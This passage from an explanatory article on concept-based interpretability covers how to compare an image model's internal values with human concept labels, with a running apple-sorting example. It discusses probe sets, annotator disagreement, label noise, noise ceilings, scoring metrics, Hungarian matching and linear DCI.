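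Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the make-up of the collections. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Vocabulary probably contributes too, since a method can use only the words in its probe set.

This is an older result from a single scene classifier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. But researchers still rely on the same collections. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) used Broden to name directions in four image networks, and an extended version of Broden for a fifth network trained on videos.

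Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the model's training data. If the aim is to check names for a particular reader, the probe set should also resemble the cases she will see. If every apple in the set has smooth skin, the check can't show that the sorter counts russeting as bruising. The larger part of SkinCon has nearly four times as many photographs of white skin as of dark brown or black skin, so a machine value for "erythema", or redness, could match the labels well overall and still match them poorly on dark skin, where redness is harder to see.

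However, the probe set should not contain the training images. Caltech warns that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large collection that engineers often use to train image networks before adapting them to a new task. A network may therefore have already seen some of the probe photographs, and it could match their labels better than it would on new ones.

### Concepts that nobody listed

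A value can only match a concept that the labels record. Suppose one of the sorter's values follows russeting exactly, but the grower's list contains only "red", "green" and "bruised". If she correctly leaves "bruised" unticked for russeted apples, the value matches none of the labels well, and the researcher may dismiss it as meaningless. If she counts russeting as bruising, the researcher may name the value "bruised". More photographs would not solve either problem, because no label is specific to russeting.

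Even experts' lists have gaps, and Daneshjou and colleagues say that their 48 terms do not include every possible description. Earlier skin datasets were much narrower. PH2 and derm7pt, for example, each record seven features associated with melanoma, so neither has a label for a value that tracks the flaking skin of psoriasis.

Adding concepts to the list helps only up to a point, because people recognise a smaller share of the concepts on a longer list, and rare concepts have few examples. In the larger part of SkinCon, only 22 of the 48 concepts apply to at least 50 photographs, and "blue" applies to five.

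A long list can also lead a method to explain a prediction with concepts the model may not have used. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from a network's activations and found that most were harder to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. For example, one method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All of these were harder to detect than a bathroom, so it is doubtful that the model recognised bathrooms by first recognising those objects. The explanation may only reflect that the objects tend to appear in bathrooms.

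Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that methods that find directions without labels may score badly because existing labels are limited. A direction could respond to something people would recognise, but Broden might have no label for it. They therefore added a test that doesn't use Broden's labels. For each direction, they collected the image regions that activated it most strongly and used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how similar those regions were. This can show that a direction responds to something consistent, but it relies on another model's measure of similarity and doesn't show what a person would call the thing.

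### Reusing labels made for another purpose

What a label means can depend on why people made it. Suppose the packing house has an archive in which export inspectors marked apples "bruised" only if the bruise was larger than 1 cm², because smaller bruises did not affect the price. A sorter could match this archive perfectly and still mislead the grower, who calls an apple "bruised" if it has a bruise of any size. If the word did not appear on her screen, she would assume the apple had no bruises.

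Labels also depend on what the annotators know. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) found that citizen scientists, volunteers who know and care about birds, labelled them significantly more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers. An ornithologist may have a stricter idea of a "dagger" bill than the workers who labelled CUB. If so, a model's agreement with their labels would be a poor guide to whether she would understand its explanations. It might be a better guide for a casual birdwatcher. Marconato and colleagues consider crowd-workers impractical in fields such as medical diagnosis, where labelling requires specific expertise.

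Some researchers use existing labels instead of asking people to evaluate a model's concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that, because human annotators produced and verified Broden's labels, agreement with those labels is an "implicit, large-scale human evaluation". Their method learned directions from a network's activations without using the labels, then gave each direction the Broden label whose image regions it matched best. In one test, 407 of 512 directions passed the threshold for a match, and these received 269 different labels.

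Reusing labels made it possible to test hundreds of directions on thousands of images, which would be a lot of work for a new group of participants. But treating the result as a human evaluation assumes that Broden's annotators and the reader mean the same things by the labels, and that a direction that passes the threshold matches the concept closely enough for the name to be informative. The second assumption is doubtful in this test. When the 512 detectors reported a concept, they were right about 81% of the time on average, but they found only about 20% of the regions that had the label. A reader who took "no sky detected" to mean that there was no sky could easily be wrong. Nobody looked at what each detector picked out and judged whether its name was suitable.

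As a compromise, Marconato and colleagues suggest training a model on general labels first, then adjusting it with a small number of labels from the intended reader. They expect this to save effort as long as the general labels contain most of the information needed to recover the reader's concepts. If the packing house's archive recorded the size of every bruise, a few answers from the grower might be enough to find the smallest bruise she counts. If it recorded only ticks, and the inspectors had also ticked "bruised" for russeting, she would have to look through the ticked photographs again to separate the two.

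## Labelling errors and real differences between annotators

If an export inspector labels the photographs that the grower has already labelled, the two will disagree about some apples. One of them may have made a mistake, or they may mean different things by "bruised". The packing house should correct any mistakes before it compares the labels with the sorter's values. If the two mean different things, there is no mistake to correct, and there is more than one human concept to compare the sorter with.

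### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor guide when a concept is rare. Suppose the grower and the inspector check 1,000 photographs for hail damage. Both say yes to 20, only the grower says yes to another 20, only the inspector says yes to a further 20, and both say no to the remaining 940. Their answers match on 96% of the photographs. But each said yes to only 4%, so they would have matched on about 92% even if they had answered at random at that rate (0.04 × 0.04 for a shared yes, plus 0.96 × 0.96 for a shared no).

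Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For hail damage it is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. This is consistent with the counts, since the inspector saw hail damage in only half of the photographs where the grower saw it.

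The two dermatologists in the earlier example, who agreed on 88% of SkinCon's boxes but ticked none of the same ones, would have a kappa of about −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same examples. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if each labelled only some of the photographs. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between labels of the same photograph and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole collection. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so "slight" against "severe" can count for more than "slight" against "moderate". For the hail photographs, alpha is also about 0.48.

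Equally reliable annotators can have a low kappa for a rare concept and a high one for a common concept, so a low kappa does not prove that anyone was careless. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes a simple model in which each annotator sometimes gives the wrong yes-or-no answer, independently of the others. Two annotators then disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other isn't. If both have the error rate η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η). The grower and the inspector disagreed on 4% of the photographs, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2% each. If hail had damaged about 2% of the apples, two annotators with this error rate would produce the counts above. If it had damaged half of them, the same error rate would have given a kappa of 0.92.

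### How often crowd-workers are wrong

Calculating an error rate requires a correct answer to compare against, unlike calculating agreement between annotators. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, which studied how to check the names of a network's units cheaply. They picked five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 300 images. The workers' answers differed from the labels in ImageNet, the source of the images, about 13% of the time.

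In the main study by Oikarinen and colleagues, workers took about 15 seconds to select the matching pictures from a set of 15. Even experienced workers will miss some matches at that speed.

The 13% is a rough figure because ImageNet itself contains errors. Penaloza and colleagues cite a study that found wrong labels on 12% of its animal validation images, so some of the answers counted as workers' errors may have been correct. The error rate may also be higher for harder tasks, since telling a faint bruise from russeting is more difficult than recognising a lizard. Using a single rate also assumes that false alarms and oversights are equally common. Ramaswamy and colleagues' study suggests that annotators may miss a concept much more than 13% of the time when they have several to look for.

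### Combining several ratings

Researchers usually reduce errors by asking several people about each image. They can then average the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, or take a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues add a third option, which uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that the concept is present.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 apples have hail damage, and each worker is wrong 13% of the time. A worker will say yes to 87 of the 100 damaged apples and 1,287 of the 9,900 undamaged ones, so only about 6% of the apples that get a yes are damaged. If a second worker checks those apples, about 76 damaged and 167 undamaged ones will get a second yes, which raises the share that are damaged to 31%. After a third yes, it is 75%.

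In general, let β be the share of images that contain the concept, and suppose that a out of m workers say yes. If the concept is present, these answers have probability A = (1 − η)^a η^(m−a), because a workers were right and m − a were wrong. If it is absent, they have probability B = η^a (1 − η)^(m−a). Bayes' rule gives

P(present | answers) = βA / (βA + (1 − β)B)

The table compares the three methods for η = 0.13 and β = 0.01.

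| Answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| one yes | 1.00 | yes | 0.06 |
| two yes | 1.00 | yes | 0.31 |
| three yes | 1.00 | yes | 0.75 |
| two yes, one no | 0.67 | yes | 0.06 |
| one yes, one no | 0.50 | no | 0.01 |

A yes and a no cancel out under this rule, so two yes votes and one no count only as much as a single yes. Majority vote would record hail damage in this case, although the apple is probably fine.

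In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, Bayes' rule with a fixed β was surprisingly only about as accurate as majority vote, though slightly better with many ratings. Replacing β with another model's guess about each image helped much more. The fixed β probably made little difference because they used the labels to compute a correlation, which is unaffected by scale. With two ratings per image, Bayes' rule gives roughly 0, 0.01 and 0.31 for zero, one and two yes votes. Majority vote gives 0, 0 and 1, which is close to three times those values. The probabilities would matter more to a grower who wanted to know whether a particular apple was damaged.

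Bayes' rule is more useful when some annotators are better than others. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's error rates along with the correct labels. It starts from provisional labels, measures how often each annotator departs from them, recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. By this reasoning, one annotator with a 5% error rate outweighs three who all give the opposite label but each err 30% of the time. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how language researchers handle disagreement, points out that such models assume each item has one hidden correct label and treat disagreement as noise around it.

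### The noise ceiling

Errors in the labels also limit how well any machine concept can score. A sorter whose "hail damage" value is right for every apple would still disagree with a worker's labels whenever the worker was wrong. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect machine concept could reach against imperfect labels.

For correlation, the ceiling follows from the error rate η and the share p of images that contain the concept. The worker says yes to a share q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η of the images, made up of correct answers and false alarms. The perfect machine and the worker both say yes to a share p(1 − η). Subtracting pq, the overlap expected by chance, leaves a covariance of p(1 − p)(1 − 2η). Dividing this by the standard deviations of the two sets of answers gives

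ρ_max = (1 − 2η) √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]

The table gives the ceiling for an error rate of 13%. The last two columns show the share of a worker's labels that a perfect machine would match, and the share that a machine that always outputs "no" would match.

| Share of images with the concept | Highest correlation, one label per image | Highest correlation, majority of three | Perfect machine matches | "Always no" matches |
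|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 87% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 87% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 87% | 86% |

When a concept appears in 1% of images, percentage agreement barely distinguishes a perfect model from a useless one. Correlation does distinguish them, but because of labelling errors, a score of 0.20 that looks like failure is close to the best possible. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that label noise may explain why their human ratings gave lower correlations than automated scoring did.

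A researcher who doesn't know the error rate can estimate the ceiling from two annotators' labels. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, the correlation between their labels is the square of the ceiling. The hail labels correlate at 0.48, so the ceiling for one annotator's labels is √0.48, or about 0.69. But if both annotators make the same mistakes because of shadows, those shared errors will raise the correlation and the estimate will be too high.

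A model can also exceed the ceiling by reproducing flaws in the labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares CUB's original labels for individual photographs with the species-wide majority labels that Koh and colleagues introduced. The two sets agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Counting only the answers that workers had marked "definitely" raised this to 84%, so unsure workers can't explain most of the mismatch, although confident workers can be wrong too. Yet bottleneck models match the species-wide labels about 96% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score so far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species.

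### What label errors do to a trained model

Bad labels do more damage when engineers also train the model on them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bottleneck models on CUB and AwA2 after flipping each concept label with a fixed probability. The table shows some of their results. The concept alignment score measures how well the model's internal representations match the concept labels.

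| Labels flipped | Species accuracy (CUB) | Concept accuracy (CUB) | Concept alignment score (CUB) | Animal class accuracy (AwA2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 41.9% |

A model's average concept accuracy can be high even when it is usually wrong about some concepts. On CUB, with 40% of the labels flipped, average accuracy was 85%. The model was right only 40% of the time about the most affected concepts, which made up about 23% of the total, compared with 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all in the less accurate group.

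Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts become harder to learn because false positive labels far outnumber true ones. For example, if a concept occurs in 5% of images and 40% of its labels flip, 41% of images are labelled as containing the concept, but only about one in fourteen of those labels is correct.

Correcting the concepts by hand afterwards did not fully repair the models. Correcting every concept would raise species accuracy to 99.8% in the model trained on unflipped labels, but to only 53.1% in the model trained with 40% flips, presumably because the part that predicts species from concepts had also learned from bad data. Correction worked better at lower noise, especially when it started with the concepts the model was least sure of. With 20% flips, correcting the ten least certain concepts raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, compared with 62% for ten chosen at random.

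These experiments probably overstate the effect of ordinary human error on CUB. The unflipped labels are Koh and colleagues' species-wide ones, which work like a code for the species. Random flips scramble that code, so part of the fall from 74% to 4% may reflect its loss rather than worse recognition of beaks and wings. People's errors also cluster on difficult images and concepts, whereas these flips were spread evenly.

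Penaloza and colleagues also flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels in CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In one CUB test they flipped more labels where the original worker was less sure, from 10% of the "definitely" answers up to 40% of the least certain ones. An ordinary bottleneck model's species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%. Its concept AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept gets a higher value than a picture without it, fell further, from 0.937 to 0.876. This model learned concepts and species predictions together, so its concept values may have carried other information about the species that kept the predictions accurate. If so, a user checking only species accuracy would not notice that the concept names had become less reliable.

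They also propose a training method that is less sensitive to errors. Ordinary training adjusts the model towards every label, whereas their method adjusts it only when the model's prediction for a concept differs from the label. A wrong label has no effect when the prediction matches it. With the confidence-based flips, this method reached a species accuracy of 79.3% and a concept AUC of 0.913. They prove that errors distort its updates less than those of ordinary training, though this is partly because all its updates are smaller.

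### Annotators who are unsure

An annotator who can't see the bird's tail shouldn't have to guess. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, had earlier studied the effects of letting people say how unsure they are. CUB's "probably" rating was little help, because nobody knows what probability a worker meant by it or which options the worker was considering. Replacing "probably" with different numbers changed the models' accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

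They therefore collected new labels. Each of 89 people described two birds from CUB on 28 features, such as bill shape, by dragging bars to show how likely each option was (e.g. "70% dagger, 30% pointed"). This produced 4,984 graded answers, which the researchers call CUB-S. Most people's stated probabilities were reasonably close to how often they were right, though the many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple make this result look better than it otherwise would. A few people were far off. On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, perhaps because dragging one bar to 100 is less work.

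When Collins and colleagues used these answers to correct a bottleneck-style model, some corrections helped and others changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not remove it. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, so the test was harder than normal use.

Researchers can also keep every annotator's answer to an image without asking anyone for probabilities. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10H, released in 2019, did this for a well-known set of small photographs, and that later researchers treated the spread of answers as a sign that an image was ambiguous. But a 70/30 split can arise because everyone is unsure, or because 70% of people are certain that the answer is yes and 30% are equally certain that it is no.

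### When the same people keep disagreeing

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate the causes of disagreement. In its simplest form, a label is the true value plus the effects of the example's difficulty, the annotator's lasting habits, and momentary slips. In the packing house, a shadow that looks like a bruise makes an example difficult and would mislead everyone. A picker who always calls russeting a bruise has a lasting habit, while a grower who ticks the wrong box at the end of a shift has made a momentary slip.

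Asking the same person twice reveals careless errors, because the two answers will sometimes differ. Comparing the stable answers of several people then reveals differences in their labelling habits. Neither comparison reveals an error that everyone makes every time, such as being misled by a shadow on an apple, so someone has to check the apple itself.

If the model has one true answer for each apple, the picker's lasting habit counts as an error on every russet. Chew and colleagues also give a version in which each annotator has their own true answer, so the picker's labels accurately record a concept that includes russeting. They propose a test of which version fits a set of labels better.

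Agreement statistics can't distinguish labelling errors from real differences between annotators. Suppose five people judge whether the apples in 100 photographs of russeted apples are bruised, and each photograph gets three noes and two yeses. If the yeses come from different people each time, and people change their answers when asked again, many of the labels are errors. If the yeses always come from the same two people, those two have a different concept of a bruise from the other three. Krippendorff's alpha is identical in both cases, because it depends on the mix of answers for each photograph and not on who gave them.

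Asking annotators for reasons can also help separate errors from real differences. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had annotators judge whether one English sentence followed from another and explain each answer. The annotators then judged whether each pairing of label and explanation was valid. Different labels with valid explanations count as real variation, and a label with an invalid explanation counts as an error. A picker who explained his label by writing "brown patch near the stalk" would show that he hadn't just ticked the wrong box.

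### How many concepts one word can have

Marti and colleagues used repeated questions to measure real differences between people. They recruited 1,799 people and assigned each a single word, which named an animal for half of them and an American politician for the other half. Each person answered 36 comparison questions about their word twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. If everyone had shared one concept and differed only through slips, two different people should also have agreed about 88% of the time.

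Marti and colleagues report much lower agreement, averaging 50% and ranging from 33% to 62% for individual concepts. The exact figures are hard to interpret because 33% can't be a simple share of matching answers. When a question has only two answers, random pairs from a large group match at least half the time, even if the group is evenly split.

The clustering is better evidence. The researchers grouped people who tended to answer alike, with a penalty for each extra group. They set the expected consistency within a group at 88%, so the method added a group only when the usual rate of slips could not easily explain the disagreement. It found about 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

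To estimate how many concepts the sample had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If many groups contain only one person, there are probably other groups that nobody in the sample belongs to. The basic method adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. For example, a sample with ten groups, including four with one member and two with two, would give an estimate of 14. A refined version gave population estimates as high as about 50 for some words.

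A second experiment gave similar results. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", answering each question twice, as before. They repeated their answers 86% of the time, and their answers about animals fell into 6 to 11 groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. In the first experiment, people expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them on most questions, even when almost nobody did.

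Repeating a question within one session may make people seem more consistent than they are, because they can remember their earlier answer. A more serious limitation for checking machine concepts is that people can compare finches with whales differently and still pick out the same birds as finches. The results show that people organise their concepts differently, but not how often they would label a photograph differently. In a classic study closer to that question, the linguist William Labov found that people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places, and disagreed more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. Similarly, the grower and the inspector would probably agree about a large dark bruise and disagree about faint marks.

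### What a majority vote erases

Every russeted apple gets three noes and two yeses, so majority vote labels all 100 "not bruised". The final labels show neither the two pickers' concept nor the disagreement. A sorter that matches these labels perfectly will still mislead both pickers. Dawid and Skene's method would have much the same result, because it would treat the pickers' consistent answers as frequent errors and give them less weight.

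Voting can also erase differences between the things people label. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels remove differences in sex and plumage. If most photographs of a species show bright red males, a brown female gets the label "red" too, even though the worker who saw her photograph correctly labelled her brown. Combining several people's answers about the same photograph would avoid this.

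Some newer methods infer separate labels for different groups of annotators. *Beyond Consensus* describes one called NUTMEG, which uses demographic groups and also estimates how competent annotators are. However, the researcher has to know which groups matter. Age and sex might not predict who counts russeting as bruising, whereas clustering people by their answers could find the two pickers without demographic information.

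### One standard or a personal one

Alignment concerns a particular person's concepts, so the obvious test is to compare the sorter's labels with those of the person who reads its screen. A standard pooled from several people's labels can differ from this person's concept, however carefully it is compiled, and may not even match the concept of anyone who contributed. Suppose three workers all count knocks as bruises. One also counts russeting and scab, another counts scab and sunburn, and the third counts russeting and sunburn. Russeting, scab and sunburn each get two votes out of three, so the majority standard counts all three as bruises, although none of the workers does. Marti and colleagues make a similar point about psychology, where an "average person" calculated from group data may not resemble any actual participant.

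The main practical argument for pooling labels is that several people's slips tend to cancel out. A grower working alone has to label the same examples again to find her slips, and she may just remember her earlier answers. Often, more than one person also reads the output. If thirty people take turns using the packing-house screen, it can't easily show each of them their own version of "bruised".

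Another argument is that people often want a word to follow a shared standard. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses the "division of linguistic labour", in which differences in expertise lead to differences in what people know about words. A shopper who counts russeting as bruising may well accept correction on hearing that a fruit inspector doesn't. An export contract may also define "bruise" differently from the grower. And if each person's own usage is the standard, a lasting misunderstanding can't count as an error. If a trainee thinks that russeting is bruising, a screen that uses the word his way would be clear to him, but he would then give buyers the wrong information. It would be better to teach him the usual meaning or print a definition beside the word.

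These arguments support pooling when people share a concept, or are willing to adopt one, and the readers know what it is. They don't justify combining the labels of people who consistently mean different things. The packing house can instead group people who mean the same thing, pool labels within each group, and compare the sorter with each group separately. The grower would then need to label only enough apples to show which group she belongs to, because she could use the other members' labels. This works if there are two or three large groups. If there are dozens of small ones, as Marti and colleagues' higher estimates suggest for some words, many readers will not fit any group well, and the packing house will have to rely on those readers' own labels.

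## Computing the match from labelled examples

Once the labels are settled, the packing house can run the same photographs through the sorter and put its results beside the labels. In these four invented rows, 1 means the grower ticked the word and 0 means she didn't.

| Apple | Sorter's "bruised" value | Label "bruised" | Label "russeted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| smooth and sound | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| russeted and sound | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
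| smooth and bruised | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| russeted and bruised | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

### Comparing one value with one label

The simplest score is concept accuracy, the share of examples on which the machine concept agrees with the label. A researcher picks a cut-off, usually 0.5, treats every value above it as a "yes" and counts the agreements. The sorter's value agrees with the "bruised" label on all four examples, so its concept accuracy is 100%.

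Russeting also adds 0.2 to the value. Anyone who sees 0.3 instead of 0.1 can tell that a sound apple is russeted, but the cut-off discards this difference. Marconato and colleagues note that most quantitative checks of learned concepts use concept accuracy, which can't reliably detect this kind of leakage.

Correlation keeps the differences. For machine values z and labels h, with averages z̄ and h̄, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

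r = Σ(z − z̄)(h − h̄) / √[ Σ(z − z̄)² · Σ(h − h̄)² ]

The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The sorter's value has a correlation of 0.95 with "bruised" and 0.32 with "russeted". The two labels are uncorrelated in these four rows, so a value that followed bruising alone would have had a correlation of 0 with "russeted". In real photographs the labels are often correlated, and then even a value that matches one label perfectly will correlate to some extent with the other.

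If the grower records the size of each bruise, correlation can also help test whether the value rises steadily with bruising (condition D2). For bruises of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm², the squared value b² has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the size. The correlation is slightly below 1 because the graph of b² is curved, although D2 allows curves. Spearman's rank correlation avoids this by replacing each number with its rank from smallest to largest, and it is 1 for the squared value. Both correlations are 0 for the hump-shaped value b(4 − b). With imperfect labels, the benchmark for these results is the noise ceiling, not 1.

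### Which scores can tell a good name from a bad one

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring how well a unit matches its proposed name. A unit can be anything that outputs one number for each input, such as a neuron, a TCAV direction or a bottleneck unit. The paper shows that methods from 19 earlier studies, though they look very different, all calculate the match from the same two lists: the unit's activations and the concept's labels.

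In one of their examples, a unit activates only on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit activates on the first three. They define recall as the share of activating images that have the label, and precision as the share of labelled images that activate the unit. (Some papers swap the two terms.) Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and have the label, divided by the number that do either. Bau and colleagues' overlap score for image regions is the same calculation on pixels.

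| Proposed name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU is highest for "pet" alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test takes the right concept for a unit and randomly deletes half of its positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds incorrect positive labels at random until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a name that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by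 at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version.

The table shows, for some of the scores, the share of real units for which each score fell. Concept AUC is the score that Penaloza and colleagues used. F1 combines recall and precision and always ranks names in the same order as IoU.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed |
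|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Concept AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | no |
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |

Two other scores passed. One was cosine similarity, and the other was AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall.

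Rare concepts explain most of the failures. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand and a unit detects it perfectly, deleting half the labels lowers concept accuracy by only 0.0005, because the unit and the labels still agree on the images without the concept, which are nearly all of them. The same deletion lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is. For concepts present in more than a tenth of the images, every score except recall responded to the extra labels on the simulated units.

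Despite its failure, Spearman correlation may still be useful for bruise sizes, because ranks are more informative when the grower has recorded a range of sizes. When most labels are 0, the result depends largely on the ranking of the many images without the concept, and that ranking may be arbitrary. Pearson correlation or F1 is therefore safer for rare yes-or-no labels.

A very common check measures only recall. In it, a researcher collects the images that activate a unit most strongly and asks people whether the proposed name fits them. Suppose one of the sorter's values responds only to large, dark bruises. Its top fifteen photographs will all show bruised apples, and everyone will agree that "bruised" fits. Nobody will see the lightly bruised apples that leave the value at zero. Adding labels to images outside the top group can't lower the score, which is why recall failed the extra-labels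 test for every unit.

Some researchers use a mixture of top-activating and random images. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each, Pearson correlation failed the extra-labels test. The sample contains far too many top-activating images, so the result behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say oversampling these images is safe as long as the calculation corrects for it.

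They also tested the scores on units whose concepts were already known. They paired every unit with every candidate concept and measured how consistently each score ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best at 0.88, followed by F1 and IoU at 0.81, accuracy at 0.72, recall at 0.67 and Spearman at 0.09. Most of these units were in a model's final layer, and units in the middle of a network may behave differently. Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement, and none of the scores measures what else a unit responds to besides the concept it is named after.

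### Matching values that have no names

Unlike the units of a bottleneck model, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder and the concepts of a model trained without concept labels don't start with names. The researcher has to work out which value goes with which label. One way is to score every possible pair of value and label, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

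Taking the best pair first can go wrong. Suppose two unnamed values have these correlations with the grower's labels.

| | bruised | russeted |
|---|---|---|
| Value A | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Value B | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A researcher who starts with the highest score will name A "bruised", which leaves "russeted" for B and gives a total of 0.90. Naming A "russeted" and B "bruised" gives a higher total, 1.45. A researcher can easily try both pairings when there are two values and two concepts, but 112 values and 112 concepts can be paired in about 10^182 ways.

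The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying every one. It first subtracts each score from the highest score, 0.80, so the best pairing is now the one with the smallest total. The differences are 0 and 0.05 for A, and 0.10 and 0.70 for B. It then subtracts the smallest entry in each row from that row, and does the same for each column. This doesn't change which pairing has the smallest total, because every pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and column. The entries are now 0 and 0 for A, and 0 and 0.55 for B. Pairing A with "russeted" and B with "bruised" uses only zeros, so no other pairing can have a smaller total. If no pairing used only zeros, the algorithm would make further subtractions until one did.

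*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* presents an image classifier that learns concepts without labels, and uses this algorithm to compare them with human annotations. After matching, the average F1 score was 0.88 for handwritten digits and 0.55 for the bird photographs in CUB. The best competing method reached 0.61 on the digits and 0.45 on the birds. The bird score illustrates that a pairing alone doesn't establish a good match, because the algorithm gives each concept the best value available, which may still fit poorly.

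One-to-one matching also handles duplicates badly. A model may store bruising twice, as b² and as 5b, and the definition of alignment allows this. The algorithm can label only one of them "bruised". It leaves the other unlabelled or, if there are enough concepts, gives it another concept's name.

When there are many candidates, the best match can also be a coincidence. If the sorter's middle layer had 512 values, all unrelated to bruising, the best of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, with 100 labels. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the match on one part of the labelled photographs and calculating its score on another.

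### Linear DCI

Pairwise scores consider one value and one label at a time. Linear DCI, short for "disentanglement, completeness and informativeness", considers all of them together. Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI in 2018, and Marconato and colleagues describe how to use its linear version to measure alignment:

1. Rescale every machine value and every label to run from 0 to 1.
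2. For each concept, fit a linear formula that predicts its label from all the machine values. Add a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' sizes (an L1 penalty), which pushes unnecessary coefficients to exactly zero.
3. Put the sizes of the coefficients in a table, ignoring their signs, with a row for each machine value and a column for each concept.
4. Measure how concentrated each row is.

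Suppose the result for the apple sorter is as follows.

| | bruised | russeted | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Value 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

The row score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread out. Let p_i be concept i's share of the row total, and K the number of concepts. The score is

D = 1 + Σ p_i log_K p_i

A value's score is 1 if it helps to predict only one label and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. Value 1 has all its weight on "bruised", so it scores 1. Value 2 has shares of 0.125 and 0.875, so it scores 1 − 0.54, or 0.46. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each row's total. The totals are 0.9 and 0.8, so the result is (0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.46) / 1.7, or about 0.74.

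Concentration does not measure accuracy. A value with the row (0.01, 0) also scores 1, although it hardly helps to predict anything. The researcher therefore also has to report how accurately the formulas predict the labels. If the predictions are accurate and every row is concentrated, each machine value has a straight-line relation to one concept. This establishes D1, the condition that each value depends on only one concept, and also D2, because a straight line always rises or always falls.

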